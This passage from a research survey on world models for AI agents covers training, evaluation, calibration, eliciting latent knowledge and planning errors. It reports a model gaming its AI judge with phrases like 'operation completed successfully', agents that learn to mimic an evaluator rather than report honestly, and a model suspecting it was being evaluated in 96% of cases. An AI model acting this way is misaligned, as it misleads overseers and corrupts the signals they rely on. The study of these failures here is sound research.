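When an agent works on a computer, the environment usually responds with text, such as an error message or a list of search results, so a language model can learn to predict the response. The largest such effort in these sources is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026). The model reads the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, then writes what the environment would return. It covers seven domains: external tools, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

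Training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. In the first, the model learned to continue the recordings, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. In the second, it learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason about the next state before predicting it. In the third, which used reinforcement learning, an AI judge scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and for some examples a program checked whether the prediction was correct.

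The model learned to fool the judge into giving it higher scores by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predicted outputs. An agent that planned with such a model would expect its actions to work more often than they do. The Qwen Team countered this by using the program checks and by requiring an exact match wherever an output has only one correct value.

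Chu and colleagues propose judging a world model by the decisions it makes possible. The Qwen Team measured this in two ways. It used the world model as a practice environment for a separate agent, and it trained the agent itself in world modeling. The table shows results for agents with 35 billion parameters.

| What the agent received | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on simulated office tasks | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
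| Practice with simulated tools | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| The same, with planned faults and obstacles | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Practice searches in fictional worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| World-model training of its own | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| World-model training of its own | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |

(The two Claw-Eval baselines differ because the experiments started from different versions of the agent.)

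Simulated practice with the tools had no benefit until the Qwen Team told the simulator what hidden state to assume and which errors to produce. In the search experiment, the team instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its result snippets, and the agent learned to open 4 pages per task, up from 2.5. An agent that practised on a real search engine went from 2.5 down to 1.5, because real snippets often contain enough information. Simulated practice led to the better score, 50.3 against 45.6, but the thoroughness it taught was a habit suited to the simulator's rules, and a less carefully designed simulator could teach a worse one.

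The Qwen Team examined the predictions that the agent wrote down before acting. After the agent itself received world-model training, the share that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, both versions met a mail server that rejected a recipient. The trained version correctly predicted that the server checks recipients before it looks up routes, and changed the right setting. The earlier version assumed the reverse order and ran out of time. This supports the view that better prediction leads to better action. However, the comparison is with the same agent before the extra training, so some of the gain may have come from simply doing more reinforcement learning of any kind.

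Agents can also consult a world model while they work. WebDreamer, an agent for websites, uses a language model to predict the outcome of each of several candidate actions, scores the predictions and takes the action with the best score. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reran this method in November with three candidates and three predicted outcomes for each, and found little benefit for agents that already had a tutorial. This is probably because a tutorial describes the result of each step. A world model should help most on tasks without written instructions.

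### Models written as programs

A language model can also write the world model as code. It reads some stored transitions, writes a program that predicts them, runs the program on the rest and corrects it wherever the prediction was wrong. For the delivery robot, the result might be:

```
def minutes(corridor, hour):
    if corridor == "long":
        return 5
    return 2 if hour < 18 else 10
```

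This program represents the porter locking the door at six, which the single number 0.9 could not. It needs little data, people can read it, and an engineer can correct it by changing one line. If its rules are right, it also makes exact predictions over many steps. But more than one program may fit the data. If the robot made no deliveries between five and seven, a program with 17 or 19 in place of 18 would fit equally well, and the language model's choice would be a guess about when porters lock doors. Programs also need inputs such as "corridor" and "hour", which a camera does not supply directly.

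### Does an agent trained without a model have one?

Many agents learn only a policy. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a world model anyway. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, and whose probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and does not choose between them at random. It can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, such as "reach the mail room, then return to the charger", and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

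√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In this method, an experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it pursues. Suppose the door is open or locked at random on each trip. The experimenter tells the robot to try the door 100 times and lets it choose whether success means finding the door open at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it chose. When r is small, a good agent chooses "more than r". As the experimenter raises r, the agent switches when "at most r" becomes more likely. If the door is open 90% of the time, it switches at r = 90. The experimenter can therefore learn the probability without seeing the door or the inside of the agent.

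With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.045. But for the 0.006 chance of hitting someone, the same formula gives a bound of 0.012, twice the probability itself. The agent could therefore be competent at every goal in the set even if its policy implied that the door never hits anyone. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn low-probability transitions, and these include many accidents.

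The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the state it wants, but not how likely. A robot that pushes a door because pushing works better than waiting would behave the same whether pushing worked 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's policy. The probabilities start to matter when an agent plans over several steps, because it has to weigh one chain of events against another.

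Real agents do not satisfy the assumptions exactly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from these agents still had low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. For agents that randomize their choices, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* requires δ to be below one half. It also shows that the theorem needs far fewer goals.

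The theorem does not imply that the agent uses the model to plan, and the model does not have to include causes. Suppose a lamp beside the door lights up whenever the door is locked. A robot can pursue any goal in this building without knowing whether the lock switches on the lamp or the lamp circuit operates the lock. The difference matters only once somebody changes the wiring, and Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

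### Learning the rules of a new game

So far, learning has meant changing parameters over many episodes, but an agent may also have to learn how an environment works within a single task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with games whose rules players must work out by playing. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted that month by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

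These scores show that the agent learned enough about unfamiliar games to win them, so systems that cannot do this are no longer the state of the art. The scores are weaker evidence of how it did so. The agent may have formed a rule such as "the blue block moves when I press left", tested it and planned with it. It may instead have recognised a type of puzzle from its training, or tried actions until something worked. The theorem does not show which, because it requires competence at many different goals in one environment, and a game usually sets only one. The gap of almost 30 points between the two set-ups suggests that part of the ability depends on the software around the network, such as how it records past moves. Asking the agent to predict the result of each move, or giving it a new goal in a game it has already learned, would provide more direct evidence.

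### Dangers that are missing from the data

A model learns little about events that are missing from its data, whatever the method. The door hits somebody on 6 in 1,000 trips by the short corridor, so a log of 100 such trips has a 55% chance (0.994¹⁰⁰) of containing no hits. A model that simply matches such a log will estimate the risk as zero.

Cleaning the training data can also remove examples of dangerous situations. The Qwen Team discarded recordings from phones, websites and desktops in which a server error or a missing file had disrupted the interaction. It also removed steps where nothing changed on the screen, usually because of a slow system or network. There was a sound reason for this, since such steps would have taught the model that actions have no effect. But the removed steps also included the kind of situation in which an agent clicks again because the first click seemed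 to do nothing, and pays twice.

The robot can fill the gaps in its model by exploring, but exploring a danger means causing it. To estimate the 0.3 chance that the door hits a person behind it to within about 0.1, the robot would need about 80 encounters and would hit about 24 people. An accurate model would let it explore more safely, but the robot is exploring in order to learn that model.

Learning from recordings, as Dreamer 4 does, avoids new accidents. However, careful people produce few recordings of accidents, so a model of their behaviour may be least accurate where a mistake would be worst. Designers can add dangers to a simulator, and the better Tool Decathlon score with planned faults suggests that such practice works, though it covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Engineers could also put a padded dummy behind the door and let the robot hit the dummy 24 times. This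 would give a good estimate for a person who stands still, but not for a child or for someone who hears the robot coming and steps back.

A designer can also have the robot treat any situation it has not explored as dangerous until data show that it is safe. The robot would then take the long corridor whenever somebody might be behind the door. It would hit nobody, but it would never correct an exaggerated estimate of the danger, just as the estimate of 0.6 remained after the building work ended.

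## How can people tell whether a model is good enough to act on?

People should test the robot's estimates before letting it act on them. The usual test compares a model's predictions with observations not used in training and averages the errors. The average is easy to compute but a poor guide to what the robot will do.

The robot still chose the correct corridor when the estimate for the door was 0.2 too high. Near the threshold of 0.625, an error of only 0.01 can make it choose the wrong one, but this delays it by only a few seconds.

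Mistakes are more serious when people are behind the door. Suppose again that somebody is there on 2% of trips, that the door then has a 0.3 chance of hitting them, and that the robot avoids the short corridor if its model predicts a risk above 0.01. Two models correctly predict no risk on the other 98% of trips.

| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated risk when somebody is there (truth: 0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 |
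| Average error over all trips | 0.0059 | 0.012 |
| Route when somebody is there | Short | Long |
| People hit per 1,000 trips | 6 | 0 |

Model Q is the safe one to act on, even though it is about half as accurate as Model P. Such reversals are easy to produce because a model can underestimate a risk of 0.3 by at most 0.3 but can overestimate it by as much as 0.7. An average error that treats both directions alike will therefore tend to favour a model that omits the risk.

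Wang and colleagues propose looking instead for decision-critical errors, which change at least one safety-relevant feature of the decision. Examples are whether a plan is permissible, how the safest plans rank, and which action the planner selects. They compare a reference model M with another model M′:

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the agent's estimate of the situation, A is the set of available plans, and M stands for the true probabilities. G lists the safety-relevant features that a model produces, which in this case are the corridors within the risk limit and the one the planner picks. When somebody is behind the door, Model P scores 1 and Model Q scores 0.

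The score does not measure how bad the changed decision is, so Wang and colleagues want testers to report it with the planner, the time horizon and the actual outcome. The score also needs a reference, but nobody knows the true probabilities outside an invented example. Comparing two learned models shows that they lead to different decisions but not which decision is right.

### Four levels of evidence

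Wang and colleagues sort the evidence for a model's safety into four levels.

| Level | What testers measure | In the delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Predictions and their uncertainty | Is the estimated risk near 0.3 when somebody is behind the door? |
| Planning | What a planner does with the predictions | Does the planner then reject the short corridor? |
| Behaviour | What happens when the agent acts | Does the door hit anyone on real trips, or come close? |
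| Sustained operation | Whether safety lasts as conditions change | If the camera fails, how soon does anyone notice, and can the robot recover? |

Success at one level does not imply success at the next. An accurate risk estimate doesn't help if somebody has set the limit on acceptable risk as high as 0.4. A good plan can fail if the robot's brakes respond late. A summer without collisions is weak evidence that the robot will be safe in the autumn, when a new tenant moves in behind the door. Even without such a change, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without a collision to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip with 95% confidence. Good outcomes also don't show that the model is accurate. If a receptionist always holds the door open, nobody gets hurt and nobody discovers that the model is wrong.

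Experiments confirm that a more accurate model does not always lead to better planning. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a more accurate model can come with worse control. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, which predicts features instead of pixels, in a test environment called TwoRoom. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. However, the comparison covered only three versions, and they also differed in how much of the past they took into account. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), reports that planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It found that the gap could be closed without changing the model, because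 the fault lay in what the planner was trying to minimise.

Tests of how useful a model is for planning may do better. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used a measure of a model's "plannable range", which researchers can compute without running the agent, to forecast whether a planner would succeed at eight further tasks. Seven forecasts were right.

The Qwen Team's results left open whether agents improved because they predicted better or just because they trained more. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They trained language-model agents to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They rewarded some agents for matching the true observation, some for matching an observation from a different moment, and some at random.

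| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Agents that had learned to predict the wrong things still got about 90% of the improvement. When the game no longer supplied a list of permitted actions, the agents trained on true observations did worst of the three trained groups. All the trained agents weighed more alternatives and repeated themselves less, which probably explains much of the gain. Better task scores after world-model training are therefore weak evidence of a better world model. These agents did not search through predicted outcomes before acting, so a planner that does may still need accurate predictions.

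The cleanest test would compare two matched agents in the same environment, one that plans with predictions and one that acts directly. It would measure their success separately for each ability, such as coping with hidden objects. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of robot benchmarks, no existing type of benchmark does all of this.

### Calibration

A planner that weighs risks needs a calibrated model, which is one whose probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 should happen 90% of the time.

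Suppose the robot's forecast for the door now varies with the time of day, and an engineer checks 400 trips by the short corridor. On 300 of them the forecast was 0.9, and the door was open on 240, or 80%. On the other 100 the forecast was 0.7, and the door was open on 50. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125.

The gap of 0.1 is harmless because the short corridor still takes only 3.6 minutes on average when the true chance is 0.8. But at a true chance of 0.5 it takes 6 minutes, so the gap of 0.2 leads the robot to take the short corridor when it should have gone the long way. The engineer can correct both gaps without retraining the model by having the planner treat a forecast of 0.9 as 0.8 and a forecast of 0.7 as 0.5.

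The 400 trips include no forecasts below 0.625, because the robot then takes the long corridor and never sees the door, so its pessimistic forecasts go unchecked unless somebody else checks the door. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. If the model gives a 0.006 chance of a hit on each of 1,000 trips, the engineer should expect six hits, but anything from 2 to 11 would be unsurprising. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless, like that of the hazard detector that gave 0.006 on every trip, whether or not somebody was behind the door. Wang and colleagues add that a model's uncertainty estimates can get worse when conditions differ from those in training.

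### Has the network learned the structure behind its data?

A network can make accurate predictions without having learned how its environment works, and this may become apparent only when something changes. The Manhattan directions that Quanta Magazine described come from research on this problem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained networks on taxi routes and tested whether their outputs were consistent with any single street map. If a network keeps track of where the taxi is, two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations. The paper concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent, because the networks often failed this test and the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs looked little like Manhattan.

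Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these networks and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections they checked. To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the activity to encode a different intersection, from which the taxi needed a different turn to reach its destination. At 94% of the intersections they could test, the network made the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

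So the network has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. This happens mostly when the taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which was rare in training. The internal signal for the current intersection weakens, another intersection's signal interferes, and the network outputs a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides that reached their destination despite forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. An engineer who knew only that the outputs were inconsistent might have tried to correct the map, even though the dynamics were right and the error was in the state estimate.

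The finding depends on the training data, which for this network came from taxis that wandered at random. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13% of intersections in networks trained on the shortest routes, and at 17% in networks trained on slightly noisy versions of those routes. Both kinds of network almost always failed when forced to take detours. Efficient drivers seldom visit the wrong street, so their routes contain little information about how to get back from one.

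A second dispute concerns networks that predict the orbits of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough for a network that had learned Newton's mechanics, but this network's predictions implied nonsensical laws of gravity, with a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. They found a similar problem in networks trained on the board game Othello. When asked to reconstruct the board, these networks often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right, because they had kept little beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

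Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to design choices. The original network received positions as thousands of separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. When trained with continuous coordinates and some added noise, a network given the last 100 positions learned the parameters of the planet's ellipse, while a network given only the last two learned the gravitational force. The ellipse gave better predictions, and it is the right model for someone observing an undisturbed planet. But an agent that fires a rocket engine changes the orbit, so the old ellipse no longer applies, while the law of gravity still does. Testing the models only on undisturbed orbits would therefore favour the one that is worse for acting.

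### Predicting a world from its rules

Language models can read an environment's rules or infer them from examples. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models predict the effects of such rules. The benchmark has 37 small worlds, each with a record of facts that an ordinary program stores and updates. In six of them, the language model must predict which facts will change and what their new values will be. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect.

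Chen and colleagues varied whether the model received detailed rules or only brief descriptions, and whether it received the true state after each step or had to continue from its own predictions. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Rules, no feedback | Descriptions, no feedback | Rules and feedback | Descriptions and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
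| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the sharp drop in the second column as a sign that the models rely on the text of the rules and have not learned how the world works. That seems too harsh, because even a model that understands how tanks work can't know how fast one fills if the description omits the rate. The models were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than at predicting the resulting values, which fits this explanation. It is more worrying that no model scored above 0.23 when predicting the state 48 time units ahead.

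In the other 31 worlds, the model has to keep the world running by reading a story in instalments and using software tools to make each event happen. If a guard opens a gate with a card that a courier brought, the courier must first hand over the card. The models completed 69% to 81% of the required items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the requirements on order, timing and cause. Causal requirements were the hardest, and their average pass rate fell from 68% when the benchmark supplied all the objects and rules to 36% when it supplied only a map. Checking only the final state would miss many of these failures, because the gate can end up open even if no one ever had the card. An AI judge decided which events had happened, so some of the scores may be wrong. The eight models also did not include the strongest public ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores do not measure what the best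 models can do.

### Can people read what a model believes?

If people could read the robot's estimate of how likely it is that somebody is behind the door, they could check it before the door hits anyone. Researchers can recover some probabilities from an agent's choices between goals, but probing is more direct. A researcher records the network's internal activity in many situations where the truth is known, then trains a simple formula to predict the truth from that activity. If the formula also works in new situations, the network contains the information.

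Even when a probe finds a description of the environment in a network's activity, the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions can be predicted from the same activity, a probe cannot show which one guides behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues therefore also edited the taxi's position and watched what the network did. Liu and colleagues note that researchers must know in advance what to look for. Probing also requires situations in which somebody knows the answer, but people most want to consult a model about things they cannot check.

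Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe. Suppose the robot is asked whether anyone is behind the door, and in training a supervisor with a second camera there rewards correct answers. The robot can earn full marks either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what the supervisor will conclude. Later the second camera freezes on a picture of an empty corridor, while the robot's microphone picks up footsteps. A robot that reports its best guess answers yes, but one that predicts the supervisor's conclusion answers no, because the supervisor will believe the corridor is empty.

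Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on answers cannot guarantee the first robot. They call an answer honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each question asks for the value of one variable. The developers and the agent use the same variables, and the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.
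- The reward goes to the answer that the evaluator considers most likely.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but does make some in at least one situation outside them.
- The training method is indifferent between capable agents, meaning that it might produce any agent that earns the best possible reward in all the training situations.

Under these assumptions, even perfect feedback cannot guarantee that training produces an honest agent instead of one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not show how often training goes wrong, so honest agents could still be the usual result. The theorem depends mainly on the last assumption, that training might produce any agent with a perfect score, which would include any dishonest agent that gets one. Whether real training is indifferent in this way is an empirical question. It may favour whichever way of answering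 is simpler, whether honest or dishonest. Developers could also try to remove the indifference by rewarding what they find inside the network as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues recommend studying.

They say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. Separating facts from claims in its training data can be seen as another attempt to break the indifference, but this remains untested. The theorem also does not cover cases where the agent's variables don't match human concepts, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be in those cases.

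By a companion theorem, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern. The theorem has further conditions, including that the answers affect only the reward. For example, if the supervisor regularly overlooks people in one dark corner and marks the robot's correct answers wrong, a robot that maximises its reward will learn to overlook them too.

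An agent's world model may also cover its own situation, including whether it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a UK government evaluation in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test is much weaker evidence of how the agent acts when it doesn't suspect a test than of how it acts when it does.

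### The learned environment as an object of oversight

Regulators face the same problem as the robot's engineer, often with less access to the model. In a Stanford University policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that AI governance has so far dealt mainly with what systems generate and what they are authorized to do. World models give regulators a third thing to oversee, the validity of the learned environment, because other systems inherit its errors. If a simulated road is less slippery in the rain than a real one, a car that trains on it may learn to drive too fast, and a driving test in the same simulation will not reveal the problem.

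Zhang and colleagues judge that no existing benchmark is adequate for assessing world models for safety-critical use. They want public funding for better measurement and, until it exists, continued field testing under current safety rules. They also want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions. Otherwise, a city that buys a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator and be unable to tell whether the shuttle is safe or only does well under conditions the manufacturer picked. Under their proposal, requirements would depend on how people use a model rather than on its type, so a model that draws concept art would face few. They consider rigid regulation premature. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, is chief executive of World Labs, which sells world models, and their brief discloses this.

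Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the proposal into questions that a deployer should answer before relying on a model. The delivery robot's owner would have to say whether the model must represent people behind doors, which real trips provide evidence that it does, where the model stops being reliable, and who tested it independently. The owner would also have to say what the robot does when it reaches the model's limits and who can stop the robot.

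These questions fit the evidence better than a single accuracy score would, since Models P and Q differ only in a case that matters for a particular use. But neither document settles how much evidence is enough. If the owner promises a risk below 1 in 1,000 per trip, 3,000 trips without a hit would be a reasonable minimum, though they would count only for the version of the model used on those trips.

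## What goes wrong when an agent plans with a flawed model?

A model that has passed its tests still contains errors. These errors can matter more in planning than their average size suggests, because they accumulate over a rollout and because planners tend to choose plans whose value the model overestimates.

### Errors accumulate over a rollout

If each step of a rollout is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 10-step rollout is right throughout about 90% of the time, and a 100-step rollout only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But real errors are rarely independent. Once a rollout has put the robot in the wrong corridor, every later prediction is about the wrong place. Other errors, such as being a few seconds off about when the robot reaches the mail room, stop mattering once it is there.

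How a model is trained affects how fast its errors grow. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained it in two ways. One version learned to predict a single step from the true previous state. The other was trained on its own rollouts, so it learned to continue from slightly wrong predictions. On recorded walks that neither version had trained on, the one-step version's error after 368 steps, or about seven seconds, was 5.9 times as large as the other's. Its single-step predictions were slightly better, though not consistently.

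### A bound on the gap

The return is the total reward over a task. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far a model's predicted return can be from the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a sharper form. The version for a task of H steps, when the model gets the rewards right, assumes:

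- The agent observes the true state and follows the same policy in the model and in reality.
- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
- In every state and for every action, the model misplaces at most a share e of the probability of the next state.

Then

|predicted return − real return| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ) / e.

The formula adds up the chance, at each step, that the model has already diverged from reality. After t steps, that chance is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. The table shows the result for e = 0.01.

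| Steps | Largest possible return | Original bound | Sharper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Over 10 steps, the prediction is off by at most 4% of the largest possible return. Over 1,000 steps, the sharper bound is close to the largest possible return, and the original bound exceeds it. These bounds apply to a fixed policy. If an agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, the bound on its loss compared with the best real policy is twice as large.

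The bound is usually loose because it covers the worst case for every mistake. In Lobel and Parr's example that reaches the bound, one state earns full reward forever, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance of falling from it into a state that earns nothing forever. Most mistakes in a corridor, by contrast, are recoverable. The bound also uses the largest e across all states, including those the robot never visits. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches.

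Jiang also points out that common training methods don't make e small. Many models are trained to predict a single next state as close as possible to the observed one. A model that always places the robot one centimetre too far left puts all its probability on a wrong state, so e is 1 and the bound is H − 1, which is useless. The model would probably still plan well, because a centimetre hardly changes the delivery time.

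### Planners select errors

Suppose the robot compares 100 routes that all take 5 minutes, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a minute. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the route with the lowest one. With 100 routes, the lowest estimate is typically about 3.75 minutes, which is 2.5 standard deviations too low. With 1,000 routes, it is about 3.4 minutes.

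In this example, the only harm is a late delivery, because the routes are equally good. The problem is worse if the model is less accurate for some routes than others. Suppose the standard deviation of its errors is 0.1 minutes for 50 familiar routes and 0.5 minutes for 50 unfamiliar ones. The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time, which will almost always be an unfamiliar one because those have the largest errors in both directions.

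*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in published world models. In the main experiment, an agent had to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results and sampled the next 300 around those, repeating this for 30 rounds. After each round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the true environment. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted results kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

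They traced this to the training data, in which the recorded positions moved half as far as the images showed. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner found oversized actions that exploited this error. After further training on corrected positions, the final plans solved 82% of the problems. The effect was stronger in seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

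*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can choose from a sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem does not imply that the planner will choose the worse policy, or that the difference between the two is large.

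The paper also derives a safe horizon, where the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) and γ is the discount on later rewards. Within it, the model cannot rank one policy above another by more than a chosen margin when the other is actually better by more than that margin. For a margin of one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps when e = 0.01 and 101 steps when e = 0.0001, so cutting the error a hundredfold extends the horizon only about ninefold. Dreamer's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps, which would require e to be below roughly 1 in 110,000. Dreamer's model is very unlikely to be that accurate, yet its policies work, which is another sign that worst-case guarantees require more accuracy than most tasks need.

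### Remedies inside the planner

One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each from a real situation in the replay buffer. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the common choice of fewer than 10 steps to the fast growth of the original bound. The drawback is that a learned value estimate has to stand in for everything after the last step, and this estimate can also be too optimistic.

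*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that this drawback can outweigh the benefit. Its agents learned from fixed recordings, and each rollout continued until the model became too uncertain, often for 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated the value of their actions. A fixed limit of 10 steps is not always the safe choice, but longer rollouts need a good measure of uncertainty to determine when to stop.

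Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce, is usually estimated with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task with different random starting points or samples of data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the estimate. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used five prediction networks in a model of the ANYmal D robot, and the networks' disagreement rose along with the real error during a rollout. An ensemble takes more computing power to train and run than a single model. To limit this, the five networks share a component that processes the recent past, so they can't disagree about anything that component leaves out.

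The disagreement u can also enter the reward as a penalty:

r′ = r − λu

Here λ sets how strongly the agent avoids uncertainty. Suppose an unfamiliar shortcut has a predicted reward of −2 and a disagreement of 2, while the familiar long corridor has a reward of −5 and no disagreement. With λ = 1 the shortcut scores −4 and the robot takes it, but with λ = 2 it scores −6 and the robot takes the corridor. Li and colleagues trained walking policies with different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the true dynamics the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. At 2.0 or above, it often stood still. A value of 1.0 worked, and a policy trained with this method on real recordings later walked on the physical robot.

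Like the rule that treats every unexplored situation as dangerous, the penalty can keep an agent from learning that it was too cautious. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines, only one of which appeared in the recordings. That machine paid out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose it, however well the other one paid. An agent without the penalty tried the other machine briefly, lost a little when it was worse and gained a lot when it was better. Exploring is worthwhile when a mistake loses a few coins, but caution is easier to defend when a mistake could hurt someone.

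Agents can also replan, using new observations to correct the predicted state. In the wall task, Tian and colleagues limited each search to 10 rounds. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan, made from wherever the first had ended, raised this to 88%. Replanning helped less when a robot arm had to move a cube, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 64% for a single long search. These agents carried out a whole plan of 25 actions before making another. Replanning after every action would correct errors sooner but would need 25 times as many searches. Replanning can't undo a collision, and each new search can again select a plan that relies on the same model error.

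Tian and colleagues' own remedy is to check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A small network infers from the predicted states how far the agent must have moved between each one and the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and it suits tasks in which successive movements add up.

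### Filters and fallbacks

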